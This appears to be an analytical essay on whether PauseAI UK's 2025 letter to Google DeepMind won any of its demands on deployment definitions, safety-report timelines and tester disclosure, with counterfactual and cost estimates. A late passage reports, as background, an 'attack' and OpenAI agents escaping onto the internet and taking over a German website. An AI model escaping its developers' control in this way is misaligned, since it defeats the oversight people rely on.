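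PauseAI asked Google DeepMind to do three things:

1. define "deployment" clearly, so that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it;
2. publish a specific timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models;
3. state, for each release, which government agencies and independent third parties took part in testing, and exactly when.

PauseAI UK repeated these demands in an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, on 29 August. Its volunteers had emailed their members of Parliament to ask for signatures. TIME and Fortune reported 60 signatories, but PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and a former defence secretary. The letter incorrectly dates the first model card to "a month later", when the gap was 22 days, and omits the 17-page update.

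Google told both magazines that it was keeping its public commitments, including those it made in Seoul. It said that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with AISI and three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but that AISI received it only after the release on 25 March. Most readers of the statement about safety checks would have assumed that AISI tested the model before its release.

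### Did Google break the Seoul commitments?

PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that Google violated the spirit of paragraph I, on assessing risks before deployment, because the first safety report came weeks late and didn't mention outside testing. It also argues that Google explicitly violated paragraph VIII, on explaining how outsiders are involved, because the company wouldn't say whether governments had taken part, even when reporters asked.

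PauseAI was right to make only the weaker accusation about paragraph I, that Google breached its spirit. The paragraph is about testing, not publishing, and Google says it ran its own tests before the release, which nobody has disproved. Google had to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and its home government is American, so the British institute, AISI, had no automatic right to the model. Google's admission to TIME makes the breach of spirit look worse. Some defenders of the letter inferred that if AISI had no early access, probably no other outsider did either. That is a guess, because TIME's article doesn't include dates for the three private testers.

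The accusation about paragraph VIII is much stronger. Google could have complied with one sentence, even one saying that no government had tested the model before release. It didn't when Fortune asked in April, in the first model card or in the update. Its best defence is that paragraph VIII has no deadline and that it did explain AISI's role to TIME, 157 days after the release. But an explanation that late is little use to anyone deciding whether to rely on the model. Another of the Seoul pledges has an exception for sensitive commercial information, but it's hard to see what secret AISI's name would reveal, and Google mentioned the institute when it launched its next major model.

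Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety practices, at first doubted that Google had broken any commitment. He pointed out that a promise to "publicly report" a model's capabilities doesn't require a company to report them on release day. He also thought that Google was among the three best companies at publishing test results, and that public release was the wrong moment to focus on because most of the risk comes from models that companies use internally.

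After someone pointed him to PauseAI's detailed document, Stein-Perlman apologised for criticising the letter without reading everything. He now agreed that, on balance, Google hadn't fully complied with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5. But he still thought the campaign had chosen a minor target, and said that maybe he just didn't care much about the commitments.

His point about timing is still useful. Requiring a report on release day could make a company rush its tests, and a participant in the same discussion preferred a deadline of a month after release. PauseAI's second demand would allow that deadline, because it lets Google choose the timeline as long as Google publishes the timeline it chooses.

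On this evidence, Google was in breach of paragraph VIII for four or five months, depending on whether its explanation was due with the model or with the first model card. Nobody has shown that it broke the literal terms of paragraph I.

### What happened to the three demands?

Google has released two major generations of Gemini since the letter. Gemini 3 came out on 18 November 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026.

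| Demand | Verdict | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Define deployment as public access | Unmet | Google treats a public preview as deployment in practice, but its framework page has no definition |
| Publish a timeline for safety reports | Unmet | Google published Gemini 3's results promptly, but without committing to do so for every model |
| Name the testers and the dates of testing | Partly met | Google named four testers for Gemini 3, without dates |

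Google's practice has moved towards the first demand. It launched Gemini 3 Pro as a preview, the kind of label that caused the dispute in March, but this time it ran its full set of early-warning tests and judged the model "acceptable for deployment", according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). That suggests Google now accepts that a public preview is a deployment. But the demand was for a clear definition, and Google DeepMind's page on its safety framework doesn't contain one. The April 2026 version of the framework added a glossary, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. A glossary entry covering public previews would meet the demand.

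The second demand has a similar problem. A comment on Zvi's newsletter credited Google with publishing Gemini 3's model card and safety results alongside the model, rather than a month later. But doing so at one launch doesn't commit Google to doing it again. In April 2025 a spokesperson had told Fortune that the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family", which specifies how often but not when.

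Gemini 4 Argon shows why the definition of deployment and the timeline depend on each other. On 30 September, Google gave the model only to trusted cybersecurity partners, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*. Google's post about the model's safety, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), is dated 13 October, 13 days later. Under PauseAI's definition, Argon wasn't yet deployed on 30 September because the public couldn't use it. Under the redrafted testing agreement set out earlier, the timeline would have started that day, because the agreement counts the first use by anyone outside the company other than the evaluator.

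On PauseAI's third demand, Google named AISI, Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode when it launched Gemini 3 but gave no testing dates. Its Gemini 3 safety report refers to the organisations that tested for chemical and biological risks only as "third party evaluator(s)". For Argon, Google disclosed before the wider release that it was taking part in the US government's voluntary early-access process. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is much longer, at 217 pages by Zvi's count in *Gemini 4 Argon*, and has separate sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. A single table of testers and dates would still satisfy PauseAI's demand better than a 200-page report without one.

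Google never promised to meet any of the three demands, so by the definition King used for boycotts, the letter won no concession.

### Did the letter win early access to Gemini 3?

PauseAI UK points to a different success. In a review of its first year, it listed among its achievements that Google gave AISI pre-deployment access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter, though it didn't claim outright that the letter was the cause.

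The evidence that AISI had this access comes from Google. In Pichai's launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, a part signed by Hassabis and a colleague mentions "early access to bodies like the UK AISI". The wording doesn't specify when the institute received the model, which version it had or what it tested. According to Google's safety report, outside testers worked on "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro, and their findings informed Google's decision about the model's risks. At least some outside testing therefore probably took place before the release, but the passage doesn't identify AISI as one of the testers.

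AISI hasn't publicly confirmed Google's statement that it had early access to Gemini 3. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025) writes that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and formed a research partnership with Google DeepMind, but doesn't mention early access to Gemini 3. In January 2026 someone in Parliament asked whether AISI had received equivalent access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government doesn't comment on which models it can access, because of "commercial and security sensitivities".

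Google probably did give AISI access, since a false claim would be risky when AISI could contradict it. But Google had also described AISI's work on Gemini 2.5 in a way that hid when it took place, so a campaign should ask for dates before claiming success.

None of PauseAI's three demands was for early access. They were about definitions, timelines and disclosure, and the letter's complaint about outside evaluation was that Google had published no substantive detail about it. This matters because a campaign that chooses its measure of success afterwards can nearly always find one. Suppose a company has ten safety practices, and each has a 30 per cent chance of improving over three months for reasons unconnected with the campaign. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one improves is:

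1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97

The campaign would be able to claim some success 97 per cent of the time, even if the company had never heard of it. PauseAI did better than most campaigns here because it published its demands two months before the letter and didn't change them, which is why they can be judged at all. Early access might be more valuable than anything on its list of demands, but it is weaker evidence of the campaign's influence.

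### What would have happened anyway?

Judging the letter's influence requires a record of what the company did before the campaign. Nolan and Kahn reported that Google had already given earlier generations of Gemini to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Isaac and Larter (2025) write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind has worked with AISI since November 2023 to test its most capable models. AISI had conducted several pre-deployment tests by early 2025, but its summary doesn't link them to particular companies.

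The public record doesn't show whether Google usually gave the institute its models before or after release, so it's unclear whether Gemini 3 was a real change or a return to normal after an exception for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google was also willing to publish safety documents again before the letter, since its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August.

A comparison with companies that the campaign didn't target can help too. In February 2025 OpenAI released its deep research tool without a safety report and published one 22 days later, the same delay as Google's first model card. In August it released GPT-5 with a report on the same day. PauseAI hadn't targeted OpenAI with its letter:

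| | Delay in early 2025 | Delay at a later major launch | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google (targeted) | 22 days | 0 days | −22 days |
| OpenAI (not targeted) | 22 days | 0 days | −22 days |

Subtracting OpenAI's change from Google's leaves no improvement to credit to the campaign. But one pair of launches from each company is far too little data to prove that the campaign had no effect. Journalists had criticised both companies in the spring. OpenAI had published on time for other models, so its delay with deep research may have been a lapse. OpenAI could also have learned from Google's embarrassment, in which case the campaign affected both companies and the subtraction hides its effect. The comparison covers only publication. An answer from the minister would have allowed a similar comparison for early access, but he wouldn't give one.

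Several other explanations for the early access are at least as plausible as the letter, and different evidence would support each one:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| The protest or the letter persuaded Google | Google first offered access after 30 June, and internal messages mention the campaign |
| Google returned to its normal practice | Records show that AISI received most earlier Gemini models before release |
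| Access came from closer cooperation with the institute | Drafts of their December 2025 research agreement already included it before the protest |
| Press criticism was enough | Google changed its plans in April or May, after Fortune's questions |
| The model itself seemed more dangerous | Google's plans tied outside testing to its own warning thresholds |
| Google was preparing for new laws | Legal advice from 2025 recommended more outside testing |

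Google may have had its own reasons to want the government's experts to look at its next model, because earlier models had shown signs of danger. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the company's early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and Google at first couldn't rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached a critical level for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. More than one explanation could be true. For example, a manager who already wanted early access might have used the letter to win an internal argument.

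Political scientists call this method process tracing. They follow a decision through dated documents and interviews, looking for evidence that only one explanation predicts. If Google and AISI had agreed on early access by May, the letter couldn't have caused the agreement. An internal message that recommended early access "because of the letter" would come close to proving that it mattered. The absence of such a message would prove much less, since employees may avoid writing that a protest group changed their plans.

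Interviewers would need to ask people at Google, AISI and PauseAI separately, and start with an open question about why the decision was made. All three have an interest in the answer. Google may not want to encourage more protests, AISI wants to keep its access, and PauseAI needs successes to show its donors.

The campaign's best-supported result is a smaller effect that is easier to trace. In April, Google wouldn't tell Fortune whether AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August, when TIME asked about the letter, Google revealed that AISI had received the model only after release. PauseAI UK had shared the letter exclusively with TIME, so the link between the campaign and the disclosure is direct and public. Another journalist might eventually have got the same answer, but after nearly five months nobody had.

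### Counting part of a success

Even a good investigation would probably end with a probability. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that AISI had a 60 per cent chance of early access to Gemini 3 without the campaign and a 75 per cent chance with it. The campaign then added:

75% − 60% = 15 percentage points

The campaign should get only part of the credit for Google granting access, because Google might have granted it anyway. In 100 imagined versions of 2025 with the campaign, Google grants access in 75, but would have done so without the campaign in 60. If the campaign never caused Google to refuse access it would otherwise have granted, it made the difference in 15 of the 75, or one in five.

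The calculation also raises the estimated cost of securing early access to one model. PauseAI UK puts its total costs at about £100,000 a year. If the protest and letter used a tenth of that, or £10,000, the invented probabilities give a cost of £10,000 ÷ 0.15, or about £67,000, for each success that wouldn't otherwise have happened. This figure depends heavily on the chance of success without the campaign, which nobody has measured. If that chance was really 74 per cent, the cost would be £1 million. If it was 30 per cent, the cost would be about £22,000.

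Learning that Google granted access doesn't help much with that number. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the campaign had no effect, leaving the chance at 60 per cent, or that it raised the chance to 75 per cent. After learning about the access, they should believe that the campaign had an effect with a probability of:

0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.56

News of the access raises an observer's confidence that the campaign worked only from 50 to 56 per cent, because access was likely with or without the campaign. An early draft of the agreement between Google and the institute could change that confidence much more.

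Campaigners also have to avoid counting the same 15 points several times. If the letter needed both the parliamentarians and TIME's coverage to succeed, the campaigners, the parliamentarians and TIME could each truthfully claim that all 15 points depended on them. A funder who added up their claims would count 45 points instead of 15.

### What the chicken estimate had that AI lacks

Animal welfare groups have tried to turn estimates like this into a measure of value for money. The researcher Saulius Šimčikas estimated in 2019 that corporate campaigns for chickens had affected between 9 and 120 years of chicken life for each dollar spent. In simplified form, his calculation was:

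years affected per dollar = (birds covered by pledges × share of pledges kept × years of difference made) ÷ money spent

The years of difference are how long the birds benefit before companies would have changed anyway because of new laws or customers' tastes. In an invented example, campaigners spend $100,000 and win pledges that cover a million hens at any one time. If companies keep 60 per cent of the pledges and the change comes five years earlier, the campaign affects 3 million hen-years, or 30 per dollar. If the change comes only one year earlier, the campaign affects 6 hen-years per dollar.

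Šimčikas's range is wide because several of his inputs were uncertain. It also measures only the number of years "affected", and a hen outside a cage may still have a hard life. Anyone comparing this work with another charity's therefore has to judge separately how much better each year became.

For AI campaigns, only the money spent is reasonably easy to estimate, and even that leaves out the time of volunteers. The other inputs are mostly missing:

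- There is no agreed unit of benefit. A hen-year out of a cage is roughly the same in Ohio and Oregon, but early access to a weak model is worth much less than early access to one that could help someone make a biological weapon.
- There is no reliable rate at which developers keep their promises. Trackers have watched hundreds of egg pledges fall due, whereas the White House study scored 16 companies on what they had published by a single date.
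- Nobody knows how much earlier a campaign makes a developer act. A year could matter a lot if models improve quickly, or hardly at all if a law is about to require the same thing.
- Nobody knows how much harm an extra test prevents. The largest benefits may come from preventing rare disasters, and a disaster that doesn't happen leaves nothing to count.

A campaign could measure something more immediate, such as the number of serious flaws that outside testers find and developers fix before release. AISI reports that its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. If Google published the equivalent number for Gemini 3, readers could see whether early access had achieved anything. They would have to interpret the number carefully, since a weak tester also finds few flaws, but they would learn much more from it than from knowing only that testers had access.

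### When the company signs the letter

A campaign is even harder to judge when its targets publicly agree with it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter from AI company employees.

Neither company promised to delay a model, publish a plan or spend money by a particular date, so this endorsement wasn't a commitment. Anthropic could have doubled its development speed the next morning without breaking a promise, though Amodei might have looked like a hypocrite. A campaigner could still use the signature to ask Amodei which pacing tool Anthropic would build first, and by when.

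Real commitments came on 12 September, when Amodei and Sam Altman made their promises about embedded evaluators. In his essay that day, Amodei also urged companies and governments to "pace the frontier", according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). The phrase matches the title of the employees' letter, so the letter's organisers might understandably have thought it had worked.

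But much else had happened by then. The Hugging Face attack was larger and more severe than OpenAI first indicated. Researchers then described what was probably a separate group of OpenAI agents that had escaped onto the internet and turned a German website into a message board. More than 15 states were investigating OpenAI. Four days before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in posts that drew responses from lawmakers in both parties. That same week, he wrote that "warning shots like the Hugging Face attack" had made agreements on pacing more viable. He is only one insider, but he credited the attack and not the letter.

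The letter may also have reflected the executives' views rather than changed them. Amodei agreed with it when he signed, so he may already have been considering the promise he made in September. Every large developer knew about both the letter and the attack, so comparing companies wouldn't settle this, but dated drafts might. If Anthropic was already planning to bring in embedded evaluators before the attack became public, the attack can't have given it the idea, although it could still have hastened the announcement. If the plan first appeared in August, in a memo about Hugging Face, the letter's organisers would struggle to claim credit for it.
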